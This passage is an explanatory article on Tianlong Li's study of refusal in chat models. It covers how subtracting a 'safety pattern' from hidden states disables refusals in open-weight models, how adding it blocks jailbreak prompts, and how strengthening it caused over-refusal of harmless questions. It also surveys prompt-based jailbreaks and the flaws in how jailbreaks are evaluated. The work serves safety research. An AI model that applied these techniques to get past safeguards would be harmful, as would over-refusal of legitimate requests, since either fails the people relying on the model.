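# Tianlong Li on jailbreaking and steering language models through representation engineering

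## Who is Tianlong Li, and what ideas does the work build on?

Tianlong Li researches natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and has published from Fudan University in Shanghai. Li's main work on AI safety is a 2024 study of why chat models refuse harmful requests and why those refusals sometimes fail. The study links refusal to a pattern of numbers inside the model, and a researcher can weaken or strengthen this pattern while the model runs. Li and colleagues have also worked on steering the personality, preferences and role-play of language models.

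### The published record

Li seems to have no public personal page, talk or interview, so the co-authored papers are the only guide to Li's views. They come from a group at Fudan University, and Xiaoqing Zheng and Xuanjing Huang are frequent co-authors. According to Fudan's faculty profile, *个人简介* ("personal profile"), Zheng is an associate professor and doctoral supervisor in the university's natural language processing laboratory, with a side interest in "biologically plausible learning". Some of Li's earliest papers with the group reflect that interest. *SpikeBERT* and *SpikeCLIP*, both from 2023, are about spiking neural networks, whose units signal in brief pulses, somewhat as nerve cells do.

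Tianlong Li is a common name. The computer science bibliography dblp had a single page for it in April 2024, *Tianlong Li*, which mixes the Fudan papers with work on network protocols, wheeled robots and cable-stayed bridges, almost certainly by several people. The Fudan address and the names of Zheng and Huang connect this Li's papers. The ACL Anthology's author page *Tianlong Li* also lists a 2026 paper that has neither. *OxyGent*, by Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), who give their address as the company JD.com in Beijing, presents a framework for building systems of many cooperating AI agents. No public source confirms that its Tianlong Li is the one from Fudan. The Fudan Li has continued to work with Zheng and Huang, and is fifth of twelve authors on a July 2026 paper, *Mitigating Position Bias in Transformers via Layer-Specific Positional Embedding Scaling*, by Wang, Ding and colleagues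 (2026), who try to stop models from overlooking information in the middle of long texts.

These are the papers that matter for steering and jailbreaking, by the date they first appeared:

- October 2023, first of three authors. Li, Zheng and Huang (2023), in *Tailoring Personality Traits in Large Language Models via Unsupervisedly-Built Personalized Lexicons*, change a model's apparent personality by adjusting its choice of words. A version with nine authors, *UPLex*, followed in 2025.
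- December 2023, fourth of ten authors. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering* trains models towards the answers people prefer.
- January 2024, first author. This is the jailbreaking study, which Li, Dou and colleagues (2024) called *Open the Pandora's Box of LLMs*. It began with three authors and grew to seven, then nine. The final version, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), has the title *Revisiting Jailbreaking for Large Language Models* and appeared at the computational linguistics conference COLING in January 2025.
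- February 2024, fourth of ten authors. *Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing* offers a cheap way to retrain a model.
- September 2024, fifth of eleven authors. *Tell Me What You Don't Know* deals with role-playing models that answer questions their character could not answer. The conference version followed in 2025.

### How a chat model produces text

A chat model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes every token's list using the lists of the tokens before it. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation.

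Li and co-authors' jailbreaking study used the smallest chat version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The model has 32 layers, and each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. A question of twenty tokens therefore produces 640 hidden states, or about 2.6 million numbers, before the model has written a word. The numbers took on their roles during training, without engineers assigning them meanings. A single number often plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so nobody can simply look up the number for "danger" or "French".

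After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Decoding uses those probabilities to choose the next word. In the common method that Li, Zheng and Huang describe in the personality paper, the program ranks the candidates, keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a set threshold, and draws one of these at random. For example, if the text so far is "She poured a cup of", the candidates might be "tea" at 0.50, "coffee" at 0.30, "water" at 0.15 and "ink" at 0.05. With a threshold of 0.95, the program drops "ink" and divides its probability among the other three. It then adds the chosen word to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

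Each token's hidden state can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect a whole question. Researchers studying how a model represents a request therefore usually look there. Li and colleagues do so in the jailbreaking study, where they state their assumption that the last token's hidden state holds the most information of any in its layer.

### How models learn to refuse, and what a jailbreak is

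A newly trained language model predicts text, and it will continue dangerous instructions as readily as a recipe. Developers add safety training afterwards. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer adjusts the chat model until it tends to produce answers the second model scores highly. If the raters prefer a polite refusal to a harmful answer, the model learns to refuse, with replies that begin "I cannot fulfill your request." Developers also employ testers to try to provoke bad answers, which is called red teaming, and use the failures for further training.

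After this training, the model produces refusals through the same layers and arithmetic as every other answer, not through a separate filter that screens requests. (Companies can add such filters around a model, but those are other programs.) The training makes words of refusal more probable after certain kinds of request, but the model may still retain much of what it learned earlier about the forbidden subject.

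A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. In the first famous jailbreaks, users asked ChatGPT to play a role, such as a deceased grandmother or a character called DAN ("Do Anything Now"). Finding such prompts by hand takes a lot of trial and error, and by 2023 researchers had automated the search. GCG uses the model's gradients (the signals used to train it) to find a string of characters that gets it to comply. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and ReNeLLM rewrites the request and hides it inside a harmless-looking scenario. Li and colleagues criticize these methods as slow and unreliable. ReNeLLM, for example, needed an average of 156.9 seconds to disguise a single request.

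Of the automated methods, GCG tends to produce gibberish, which a filter can catch by its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a reference model. AutoDAN's prompts read like ordinary prose and get past that kind of filter. A defence that checks only the wording of a request is therefore always somewhat vulnerable to new wording, which is one reason to look inside the model.

### Changing the prompt, the weights or the activations

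All the jailbreaks above work through the prompt and leave the model itself unchanged, and anyone with access to a chat window can try them. The same is true of benign uses, such as asking a model to be more cheerful. But prompting is imprecise. Li and colleagues point out in the personality paper that models are sensitive to small changes in phrasing, and that a prompt gives no good way to ask for slightly more or less of a trait.

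A second option is to change the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how each layer computes its output. Training does this, and retraining a finished model on new examples is called fine-tuning. The change lasts until someone undoes it, but it takes computing time, and a developer has to repeat the work for each model. Li and colleagues add that a model fine-tuned towards one personality trait is hard to switch to another without fine-tuning it again.

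Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a particular text. It does not change the weights, which are the same for every text. A small program alters the hidden states, which are the activations passed from one layer to the next. The strength of the effect depends on the size of the alteration, and the effect ends when the program stops.

The two kinds of change can overlap. The representation editing method in the February 2024 paper whose first author is Muling Wu keeps the original weights frozen and learns fixed numbers to multiply each layer's hidden states by, then others to add. This is training, because the numbers are learned from examples, but they act on activations. According to the paper, the method trains 25,700 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning and 32 times fewer than LoRA, a popular method that also reduces the number of trained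 parameters, with comparable or better results on the models tested.

Who can read and alter a model's hidden states depends on how the developer releases it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Llama 2, run it on their own machine, and change every hidden state. Users of a closed model can only send text to the company's servers and get text back, so only the company can steer the hidden states. Li and colleagues describe their attack as one for users with full access to a model, and their defence as one for developers who offer only an interface. They list the need for full access among the study's limitations, so the attack does not give users a way to jailbreak a closed chatbot through prompts.

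### Representation engineering

Representation engineering is the practice of reading or changing a model's behaviour through patterns in its hidden states. In a simplified example, a model's hidden states contain just two numbers, and someone wants to find out how it represents politeness. They write several requests, each in a polite and a blunt version, and record the hidden state that each version produces.

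| Request | Polite version | Blunt version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the window | (5, 2) | (1, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Send the report | (7, 6) | (3, 7) | (4, −1) |
| Pass the salt | (6, 4) | (2, 4) | (4, 0) |

The first number is always 4 higher in the polite version, while the second varies with the subject of the request. The average difference is (4, 0), and this is the model's "politeness direction", as far as we can tell from three examples.

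The direction has two uses. One is reading. In the polite versions the first number is 5 or more and in the blunt ones it is 3 or less, so a new sentence with the hidden state (6, 1) is probably polite. The other is steering. If the model is about to reply from the state (2, 5), which is on the blunt side, a program can add the direction and move it to (6, 5), and the reply should come out more courteous. In symbols, with h for the hidden state, v for the direction and c for the strength of the push:

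h′ = h + c · v

A negative c makes the reply blunter. A very large c, positive or negative, isn't useful. With c = 10, the state becomes (42, 5), which is far from any state that occurred in training, so the model will probably produce nonsense.

Real models are harder to work with than this toy example. A direction is spread over thousands of numbers, and the examples may differ in more ways than the researcher intended. If all the polite sentences are also longer, the "politeness direction" will be partly a length direction. Researchers therefore use contrast pairs, two texts that match in nearly everything except the property of interest. Reading a pattern also proves little by itself, because the pattern can accompany a behaviour without helping to cause it, just as a barometer reading accompanies the weather. A better test is to change the pattern and check whether the behaviour changes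 while the model's other abilities hold up.

Two works from 2023 brought this approach to large language models in the form that Li took up. In *Activation Addition*, Alex Turner and colleagues ran a model on two short contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and added the difference back in while the model wrote about something else. The text shifted towards the first prompt. The method required no retraining, and a single pair of prompts could be enough. The models were small and old even then, including GPT-2 from 2019, so the work showed that steering was possible more than it showed how well steering would work on a modern chatbot.

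Andy Zou and colleagues named the field later that year in *Representation Engineering* and developed the technique into a general approach. Their method collects hidden states for many contrasting inputs, uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the direction along which they differ most consistently, and then tests that direction by steering the model with it. They applied the method to honesty, among other things, and reported that they could make models more truthful. They drew partly on neuroscience, where David Barack and John Krakauer had contrasted two ways of explaining thought. One traces the connections between individual neurons. The other, which they called Hopfieldian, looks at patterns of activity across populations of neurons. Representation engineering applies the Hopfieldian view to artificial networks.

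Zou and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless instructions produce different patterns in a model's hidden states, and that this difference can persist even when a jailbreak gets the model to comply with a harmful request. Li and colleagues name this work as their starting point. They go further by hypothesizing that such a pattern, which they call the "safety pattern", triggers the refusal itself.

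## What did the jailbreaking study do, and what did it find?

Li and co-authors tested their idea of a safety pattern by changing the pattern's strength. Weakening it made models that had refused almost every harmful request answer almost every one, and strengthening it stopped most jailbreak prompts from working. The drop in refusals is too large to be a measurement error. It is less clear how many of the answers contained anything dangerous, because the main measure was whether the model answered at all.

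### From attack to explanation

In the first version, from January 2024, the authors tested only two models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, and called the pattern the "defense representation". In February 2024, they presented weakening the pattern as an attack and strengthening it as the matching defence.

Later versions of the paper put more emphasis on explaining why models are vulnerable. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review and test of jailbreak methods, cites the paper under an intermediate title, *Rethinking Jailbreaking through the Lens of Representation Engineering*. In the abstract of the final version, from COLING 2025, Li and colleagues say that researchers have proposed various defences but have done little to find out what causes the vulnerability. They also play down the attack, saying that they did not try to maximise its success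 rate.

This change affects how to read the results. An attack only has to get dangerous information out of a model, but if the method is an explanation, the pattern should control refusal without changing other behaviour, including answers to harmless questions. The study relied on attack success rates throughout, and its final version leaves out an awkward February result about harmless questions.

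### Finding the safety pattern

If a safety pattern triggers refusals, a jailbreak prompt would work by disguising the request enough to keep the pattern weak. The same mechanism would then explain both refusals and jailbreaks.

To find the pattern, Li and colleagues wrote JailEval, a set of 90 contrast pairs, with ten on each of nine themes, including privacy, adult content, unlawful acts, politics, misleading claims and national security. The two questions in a pair have the same sentence structure and differ in one or a few words. In an invented example, one question might be how to get into a neighbour's locked shed without permission, and the other how to get into one's own. The researchers ran both questions in each pair through the model and compared the hidden states.

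The difference between two such hidden states may partly reflect harm and partly reflect whatever else the changed words brought in, such as neighbours. A pair of questions about elections will differ in other ways from a pair about sheds. Li and colleagues therefore measured how much the difference in each number in the hidden state (each "feature") varied from pair to pair. They kept the features whose difference was steadiest and set the rest of the pattern to zero. They reasoned that anything tied to the subject of a question should vary with the subject, while anything tied to refusal should shift in much the same way each time.

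The authors explain this with an analogy about a housing estate. One thief comes for jewellery, another for watches and another for drugs. Each wakes a different resident, but the security guard reacts to all three. Someone who compared the lists of who was awake could identify the guard without knowing anything else about the estate.

They then tested whether the choice of features mattered. With the steadiest features, the smaller Llama 2 model's replies had an average perplexity of 4.91, which indicates ordinary fluent text. The average was 185.05 with the least steady features and 230.99 with randomly picked ones, which indicates gibberish. Altering the hidden states by the whole difference, without selecting features, also produced muddled and sometimes garbled replies. The selection clearly matters, but this doesn't prove that every selected feature is about refusal. If the harmful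 question in each pair tends to contain a more sinister word, a feature that responds to sinister words would also be steady.

Li and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they write in the abstract that "just a few pairs" of questions are enough to detect the patterns. The main experiments on the two Llama 2 models used most of the 90 pairs, and with fewer pairs the attack worked less well and the text became less fluent. Still, even 90 pairs is tiny compared with the amount of data used in safety training.

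### Weakening the pattern

The authors then weakened the pattern by subtracting it from the model's hidden states while the model ran, or strengthened it by adding it to them.

The final version covers eight open-weight chat models with 6 to 34 billion parameters. Three are Llamas from Meta (Llama 2 7B and 13B, and Llama 3 8B), two are Yi models from the Chinese company 01.AI, and the others are Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B. The authors tested them on three collections of harmful requests:

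- AdvBench, 520 instructions that researchers use very widely in work on jailbreaks.
- HarmfulQ, 200 openly toxic questions on subjects such as racism and sexism.
- Sorry-Bench, a newer collection that covers several dozen kinds of unsafe request.

Weakening the pattern raised the attack success rate on AdvBench from 0.39% to 96.92% for Llama 2 7B and from 1.15% to 99.42% for Llama 3 8B. That means Llama 2 7B answered 504 of the 520 requests, up from about two.

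These two models are good test cases because they refuse nearly all harmful requests before any jailbreak is applied. A high success rate means less for a model with weak safety training. Huang and colleagues, for example, excluded Mixtral, a larger model from the makers of Mistral 7B, from their tests because it failed to refuse about 40% of AdvBench without any jailbreak.

The authors also compared their method with earlier ones on AdvBench:

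| Method | What it changes | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | The prompt | 4.42% | 4.81% |
| Cognitive Overload | The prompt | 4.62% | 41.92% |
| GCG | The prompt | 43.10% | No result |
| ReNeLLM | The prompt | 50.19% | 49.23% |
| Zou and colleagues' representation engineering | Hidden states | 72.12% | 76.15% |
| Weakened safety pattern | Hidden states | 96.92% | 95.69% |

Altering a model's hidden states unsurprisingly works better than rewording a prompt, and Li and colleagues say this result is not a practical advantage. The comparison with Zou and colleagues' method is more interesting because both methods alter hidden states. The gap of about 20 to 25 percentage points suggests that selecting the steady features helped.

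Weakening the pattern barely changed Llama 2 7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers school and university subjects. The model scored 47.04 normally and 46.89 with the pattern weakened. This is good evidence that the intervention did not seriously damage the model's knowledge, but weaker evidence about its long answers, because an MMLU answer is a single letter.

For longer text, the authors relied on perplexity. They call the change minimal, but Yi 34B's perplexity nearly doubled, from 14.69 to 27.08. In the test of feature selection they had put the normal range at 10 or below, so Yi 34B was outside it even before they altered the pattern. The rise may not reflect damage, because refusals are made of stock phrases that are easy for any reference model to predict, and a model that stops refusing and starts giving long answers should score somewhat higher anyway. Perplexity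 can't distinguish that harmless cause from a real loss of quality, or show whether a fluent answer is correct.

Li and colleagues also recorded the hidden states for 200 harmful requests from AdvBench and 200 harmless ones. They used t-SNE, a method that reduces the thousands of numbers in each state to a point on a flat map. The harmful and harmless requests normally formed separate clusters, but the clusters merged when the researchers weakened the pattern. Jailbreak prompts sat nearer to the harmless requests than plain harmful requests did, and strengthening the pattern moved the jailbreak prompts back towards the harmful side.

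This fits the hypothesis well, especially the position of the jailbreak prompts, which the authors did not use to build the pattern. The merging of the clusters is weaker evidence. The pattern comes from the average difference between harmful and harmless questions, so subtracting it from harmful requests should bring them closer to harmless ones whether or not it has anything to do with refusal. t-SNE is good at showing which points are close neighbours but can distort the distances and directions between clusters, so the arrows the authors draw across the map are suggestive at best.

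### Strengthening the pattern

If the pattern drives refusal, strengthening it should make a model refuse requests it would otherwise answer. Li and colleagues collected jailbreak prompts of three kinds, 50 of each, all of which had worked on the model. After they strengthened the pattern, 8, 9 and 5 of these prompts still worked, or 22 out of 150, so the intervention stopped about 85% of them. These figures are more modest and more believable than the result in an earlier version of the paper, which used prompts from ReNeLLM, GCG and PAIR and described all the disguised prompts as ineffective after strengthening.

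This result is strong on its own because the same pattern works in both directions, which is harder to explain away than a one-way effect. If subtracting the pattern had merely broken something in the model, we would not particularly expect adding it to bring the refusals back.

In February 2024, Li and colleagues found that strengthening the pattern also made the models refuse every harmless test question. A model that refuses everything stops every jailbreak, but this over-refusal would make a chatbot useless. They therefore added a detector, with a reported accuracy of 99.36%, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so that the defence would not have to apply to every request.

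The detector makes the defence usable in a product, but it also makes the safety pattern less important to that defence. A developer with a program that recognizes harmful requests more than 99% of the time can have the system decline them with a standard message, without altering any hidden states. Even a 99.36% accurate detector would make quite a few mistakes in a busy service. If its error rate were the same for harmful and harmless requests, it would wrongly flag about 6,400 out of a million harmless messages a day.

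The final version reports neither the over-refusal nor the detector. The only limitations it lists are the need for full access, the laborious choice of settings and the risk of abuse. Leaving out the over-refusal matters because it bears directly on the paper's main claim. If strengthening the pattern makes a model refuse harmless questions too, the pattern may be closer to a general tendency to refuse than to a sense of what is harmful. The authors may also have turned the strength up too far in February, and a gentler push would stop jailbreaks while leaving ordinary questions alone. Finding out would require both the number of jailbreaks stopped and the number of harmless questions refused at the same strength, but the final version reports only the first.

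### What counted as a successful attack

The attack success rate depends on how success is judged, and the study used two methods. The first checked replies against a list of typical refusal phrases, such as apologies, and counted a reply as a success if it contained none of them. The second, which produced the headline figures, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to judge whether the reply essentially answered the question and did not refuse it. The researchers did not ask GPT-4 whether the answer was harmful, correct or useful to a criminal.

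The paper gives nine examples of successful jailbreaks, one for each theme, and the one for adult content shows the problem. The question is about techniques for filming pornography, but the altered model responds with tips for filming nature documentaries instead of answering it.

Some of the other examples hardly count as harmful. One person asks about their chance of developing type 2 diabetes, another asks how a government can keep its surveillance work from leaking, and a third wants help promoting the idea that the White House is visible from space. Llama 2 was famously cautious and tended to decline or hedge on questions like these. If the contrast pairs contain many of them, the pattern may partly reflect everything Llama 2's developers trained it to avoid, including requests that aren't dangerous.

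In the final version, people also checked 50 outputs per setting on two of the eight models. This was a useful check on whether GPT-4 could recognize a refusal, but less useful as a check on harm, because the human judges answered the same question as GPT-4. The other six models had no human check.

Loose judging was normal in the field at the time. Huang and colleagues reviewed 37 jailbreak methods, including Li's, and found that most of the papers still used AdvBench and lists of refusal phrases. They then built a stricter test that lists specific things a useful answer to each harmful question would have to contain, and scores a response by the share it includes. The best method averaged about 30% on this test, although the success rates claimed for several methods elsewhere were above 90%.

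They did not test Li's method. The most similar method they tested was SCAV, which also attacks a model through its hidden states, and it scored 34.72% on Llama 2 7B. This doesn't show that Li's true rate is about 35% rather than 96.92%, because the methods and questions differ, and the stricter test gives half marks for half an answer where Li's judge gives full marks. But the share of questions a model answers can clearly be much higher than the share it answers helpfully.

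Huang and colleagues also measured how often judges count failed attacks as successes. Checking replies against a list of refusal phrases wrongly counted 74% of garbled replies as successes, and 73% of replies based on a misreading of the question. The AI judges they tested did better, but still had error rates of about 11% to 39% on those two kinds of reply. Li's use of GPT-4 for the main figures was therefore sensible, but asking GPT-4 only whether a reply is a refusal can't catch off-topic replies.

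More recent work on one of the same models supports this. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B and two other models, using 50 requests from AdvBench. The average success rate was 68.3% with a list of refusal phrases, 20.0% with a trained classifier, and 26.8% with an AI judge that also scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The most extreme case was an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, which scored 96.0% by refusal phrases and 2.7% with the stricter AI judge. The researchers read the final replies from one of the models and found that 31 of 50 had just translated the request back into English.

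Nguyen and colleagues also asked Llama 2 7B each of the 50 requests 100 times without a jailbreak. Every request got through at least once by the list of refusal phrases, and half did by the stricter judge. Li's starting figure of 0.39% is a fair estimate of how often the unaltered model answers when someone asks once, but a user who keeps asking could get a good deal more out of it. Weakening the pattern seems to make the model answer nearly every time, rather than occasionally.

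Many of AdvBench's requests are near-duplicates, which is why Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of 50. Li's 520 requests therefore provide less evidence than 520 independent ones would, but the difference between two answers and 504 is so large that this hardly matters.

The tests have two further problems. In the first version, the test questions seem to overlap with those used to find the pattern, so a good result on them would show only that the method works on examples used to develop it. The later tests on AdvBench, HarmfulQ and Sorry-Bench largely deal with this, since their requests come from elsewhere. Li and colleagues also adjusted the intervention for each model, and for some models they used different settings on different test sets. If they chose those settings by looking at results on the same questions, the published rates are closer to a best case than to what new questions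 would give.

None of this changes the basic finding that the models almost never refuse when the pattern is weak. Even if only a third of the altered Llama 2 7B's answers on AdvBench were really harmful, the rate of harmful answers would still have risen from under 1% to about 32%, and the alteration barely affected the model's exam score.

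## What does the study show about how fragile safety training is?

The study is strong evidence that anyone who can run and alter a model can cheaply switch off its refusals. It is weaker evidence about why ordinary jailbreak prompts work, and later research suggests that Li's explanation of them is only partly right. The argument that safety training is fragile combines four claims:

- Refusal is separable from a model's general ability.
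- A small set of examples is enough to find it.
- Anyone who holds the weights can undo it.
- Jailbreak prompts succeed because they fail to trigger the same pattern.

The experiments directly support every claim on this list except the one about jailbreak prompts, which rests mainly on maps of hidden states and the test with a strengthened pattern.

### Removing refusal from a model

Exam scores are the best evidence that refusal is separable from a model's other abilities. Besides MMLU, Li and colleagues gave the models two Chinese exams of the same kind, C-Eval and CMMLU. In the six models outside the Llama 2 family, weakening the pattern changed no score by more than 0.53 percentage points. Falcon 7B's results mean little because it scored between 25% and 27.5%, about what guessing would give on four-option questions. But Yi 34B scored well above chance, between 73% and 83% on the three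 exams, with or without the change.

A model can stop refusing requests and still keep its knowledge. This doesn't show that the pattern contains only refusal, because Li and colleagues did not check whether the altered models had also stopped giving warnings, correcting false premises or admitting ignorance.

The claim about the weights is the least surprising, because Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training, even when the user does not intend it. Li and colleagues showed that this can also be done without any training, using 90 pairs of questions or fewer. We can't infer much from either result about how well safety training works against someone typing into a chat window.

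### What contrast pairs can't separate

One JailEval pair consists of the questions of how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. A model's hidden states for the two questions may differ in at least three ways. The state for the bomb question may reflect the harmfulness of the request, an upcoming refusal, and the word "bomb" itself, which could also appear in a question about wartime history. Subtracting one hidden state from the other gives a mixture of all three.

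Averaging over many pairs does not help if the three nearly always occur together. In the February version, Li and colleagues used only pairs in which the model refused the harmful question and answered the harmless one, so harm and refusal always coincided. To separate them, a researcher needs requests where they come apart:

| Request | Harmful? | Alarming word? | Refused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful half of a contrast pair | Yes | Often | Yes |
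| Harmless half of a contrast pair | No | Rarely | No |
| Question about "killing" a computer program, put to an overcautious model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful request inside a successful jailbreak | Yes | Sometimes | No |

Contrast pairs supply only the top two rows. Li's pattern could therefore consist mainly of harm recognition or of a tendency to refuse, and weakening it would stop refusals either way. The difference matters to a developer because, if the altered model still represents a request as harmful, another program could use that signal to block the answer.

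More closely matched questions can separate some of the factors involved. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals on safety grounds with refusals for lack of knowledge, such as declining to give details about a person who does not exist. They built 213 sets of four questions. Each set has one question for each kind of refusal and a version of each that the model should answer. The four questions in each set share the same topic and form.

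The team tested three models and a retrained version of each. At the layer where the directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals agreed most, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals was also right about 80% to 86% of the time on knowledge refusals. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals was right only 58% to 63% of the time on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%.

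Much of what Li's contrast pairs capture is therefore probably a general tendency to refuse. That would help explain why strengthening the pattern made models refuse harmless questions in February 2024. But even these sets do not separate harm from refusal, because Son and colleagues kept only the sets in which all six models refused and answered as intended.

### One direction or several?

In June 2024, five months after the first version of Li's paper, Andy Arditi and colleagues published *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which prompted many further studies. According to *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026), Arditi and colleagues found that removing one direction from the hidden states was enough to jailbreak a model fully. Li's method subtracts a fixed pattern, while theirs differs slightly by removing however much of the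 direction each hidden state contains. In the earlier politeness example, where the direction runs along the first number, their method would turn both (6, 5) and (3, 5) into (0, 5).

Li's method could find only one direction per layer, even if refusal has several independent parts, because it averages differences into a single list of numbers.

In 2025, Tom Wollschläger and colleagues identified several independent refusal directions, according to *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026). (This Li is Yang Li of Iowa State University.) *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, from the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, presents an algorithm that finds a group of refusal directions within seconds in Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models. The algorithm did better than the alternatives in a test that removed the directions, but its developers plan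 to study how the groups found by different methods relate to each other.

These findings are compatible with the 2024 result. If removing a direction stops a model from refusing, then refusal depended on that direction, but it may depend on other things too.

According to a summary by Chowdhury and colleagues, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that the signal for harm appears at the tokens of the request and the signal for refusal at the tokens after it. They also found that some jailbreaks weaken refusal without changing the model's judgement of harm. Li and colleagues recorded only the last token, so if Zhao and colleagues are right, the "safety pattern" may have more to do with refusing than with recognizing danger.

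### What jailbreak prompts do inside a model

If Li's explanation is right, a successful jailbreak prompt should leave the pattern weak. The strengthening test is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a hard enough push towards refusal might also stop a jailbreak that worked in some other way. In the final version of the paper, Li and colleagues also ran this test on only one model, Llama 2 7B.

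Ball and colleagues tested the idea more broadly, with 26 types of jailbreak, 352 harmful requests and seven models. For each type that worked, they averaged the difference between hidden states with and without the jailbreak to get a "jailbreak vector". They then subtracted one type's vector while the model processed successful jailbreaks of the same and other types. In the four models with weaker safety training, the average success rate fell from 100% to below 14% for every vector. Subtracting a random vector of the same length lowered it to between 57% and 71%. Very different prompts, including GCG's gibberish, therefore seem to have something in common inside the model.

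Part of what the jailbreaks share is a weaker harm signal. Successful jailbreaks lowered it in most of the models, as Li's account predicts, but the size of the drop did not track the success rate. Asking for the answer as a poem lowered the signal about as much as any other jailbreak, yet it worked on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on Llama 2. When Ball and colleagues removed the harm component from the jailbreak vectors and repeated the test, the average jailbreak success rate on Vicuna 13B rose from 2% to 48%, so the vectors had lost much, but not all, of their power to stop jailbreaks. For another model, MPT 7B, removing the harm component made almost no difference.

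He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakScope*, looked at individual parts of the network. They studied seven jailbreak methods on five models, including three of Li's, and identified the attention heads that contributed most to refusing and to agreeing. (An attention head is a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens.) They conclude that all the jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal and strengthen the affirmative one. Their own measurements for Llama 2 7B don't quite bear this out. Here 1 is the refusal head's normal activity on plain harmful requests, or the affirmation head's on harmless ones:

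| Prompt | Refusal head | Affirmation head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| GCG | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 |

DeepInception, which wraps the request in nested fictional scenes, fits Li's explanation very well, but GCG and PAIR do not, because the refusal head stayed at full strength. Refusal may depend on many other heads, so the pattern as a whole could still have been weaker, but it looks doubtful that every jailbreak simply avoids triggering refusal. He and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by their hidden states. In Llama 2 7B, PAIR and AutoDAN prompts looked harmless in the early layers and harmful in the late ones. As they point out, this doesn't show that the model uses that information when it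 refuses.

Experiments with role-play prompts suggest how a model might represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. Chowdhury and colleagues placed requests from AdvBench and another collection, HarmBench, inside four role-play scenarios. Refusal rates in four models fell from 41–99.4% to 0–10.4%. They also paired each harmful request with a harmless counterpart and measured the difference between the model's hidden states for the two, both at the request itself and at the tokens that introduce the model's answer.

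When a jailbreak worked on an AdvBench request, the late layers of three models kept 75% to 80% of the usual difference at the request, measured along its original direction. At the start of the answer, they kept only 9% to 14%, compared with 26% to 30% when the model still refused. For two of the models, the plain requests had a standard opening instruction that the role-play prompts lacked, which makes the comparison less clear. But Gemma 2 9B had no such instruction in either condition and showed the same pattern.

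These results support a revised version of Li's explanation. The signal does weaken near the start of the answer, roughly where Li and colleagues measured it, but the model may still represent the request as harmful a little earlier. Changing the hidden states at the start of the answer also restored many refusals, so the signal there affects what the model does.

### How far can the maps be trusted?

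Li's maps used 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. Gao, Geng and colleagues argue in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2025) that samples of this size have misled several research groups. When they used 100 prompts of each type, as an early version of He's study did, most jailbreaks fell on the harmless side of a straight dividing line. With 5,000 of each, about half of the jailbreaks lined up with the harmful prompts. They then mapped more than 32,000 prompts and found that jailbreaks mostly moved into regions of their own, away from the harmful cluster.

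Studies also disagree about where in the model jailbreaks take effect. In February 2024, Li and colleagues found that the pattern's values were largest in the layers near the output, and that weakening it there raised the jailbreak success rate most. Gao and colleagues found the strongest shifts in the low and middle layers. The findings may partly describe different stages, because a change in an early layer passes through all the later ones. Large values near the output are also weak evidence by themselves, since hidden states tend to grow from layer to layer.

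Gao's maps are also limited because they come from one model with weak safety training, Vicuna 7B, and because groups that overlap on a flat map can still be far apart in thousands of dimensions. In *SafeInt*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the full hidden states of four models. The classifiers distinguished harmless requests, plain harmful requests and GCG jailbreaks with over 95% accuracy from about the tenth layer onwards. Wu's and Gao's results differ on how cleanly the groups separate, but both suggest that models don't simply represent a jailbreak prompt as a harmless request.

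### Does fine-tuning protect a model?

Li and colleagues stated in the first version of their paper that fine-tuning does not affect their method, but they did not test this. A proper test would be to fine-tune a chat model, ideally to strengthen its refusals, and then try both the pattern extracted before fine-tuning and one extracted afterwards.

Two later results bear on the claim indirectly. He et al. found the most important refusal and affirmation heads in the same positions in the Llama 2 chat model and Vicuna. The two were trained separately from the same base model, so the match suggests that the heads' roles partly predate safety training. Son et al. gave three models extra training in refusal, and the similarity between the models' safety and knowledge directions fell by only 0.01 to 0.05.

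The claim is therefore plausible for ordinary fine-tuning, especially since someone with the weights could extract a new pattern afterwards, but it is less plausible for training designed to resist this kind of steering.

### Defences that act on hidden states

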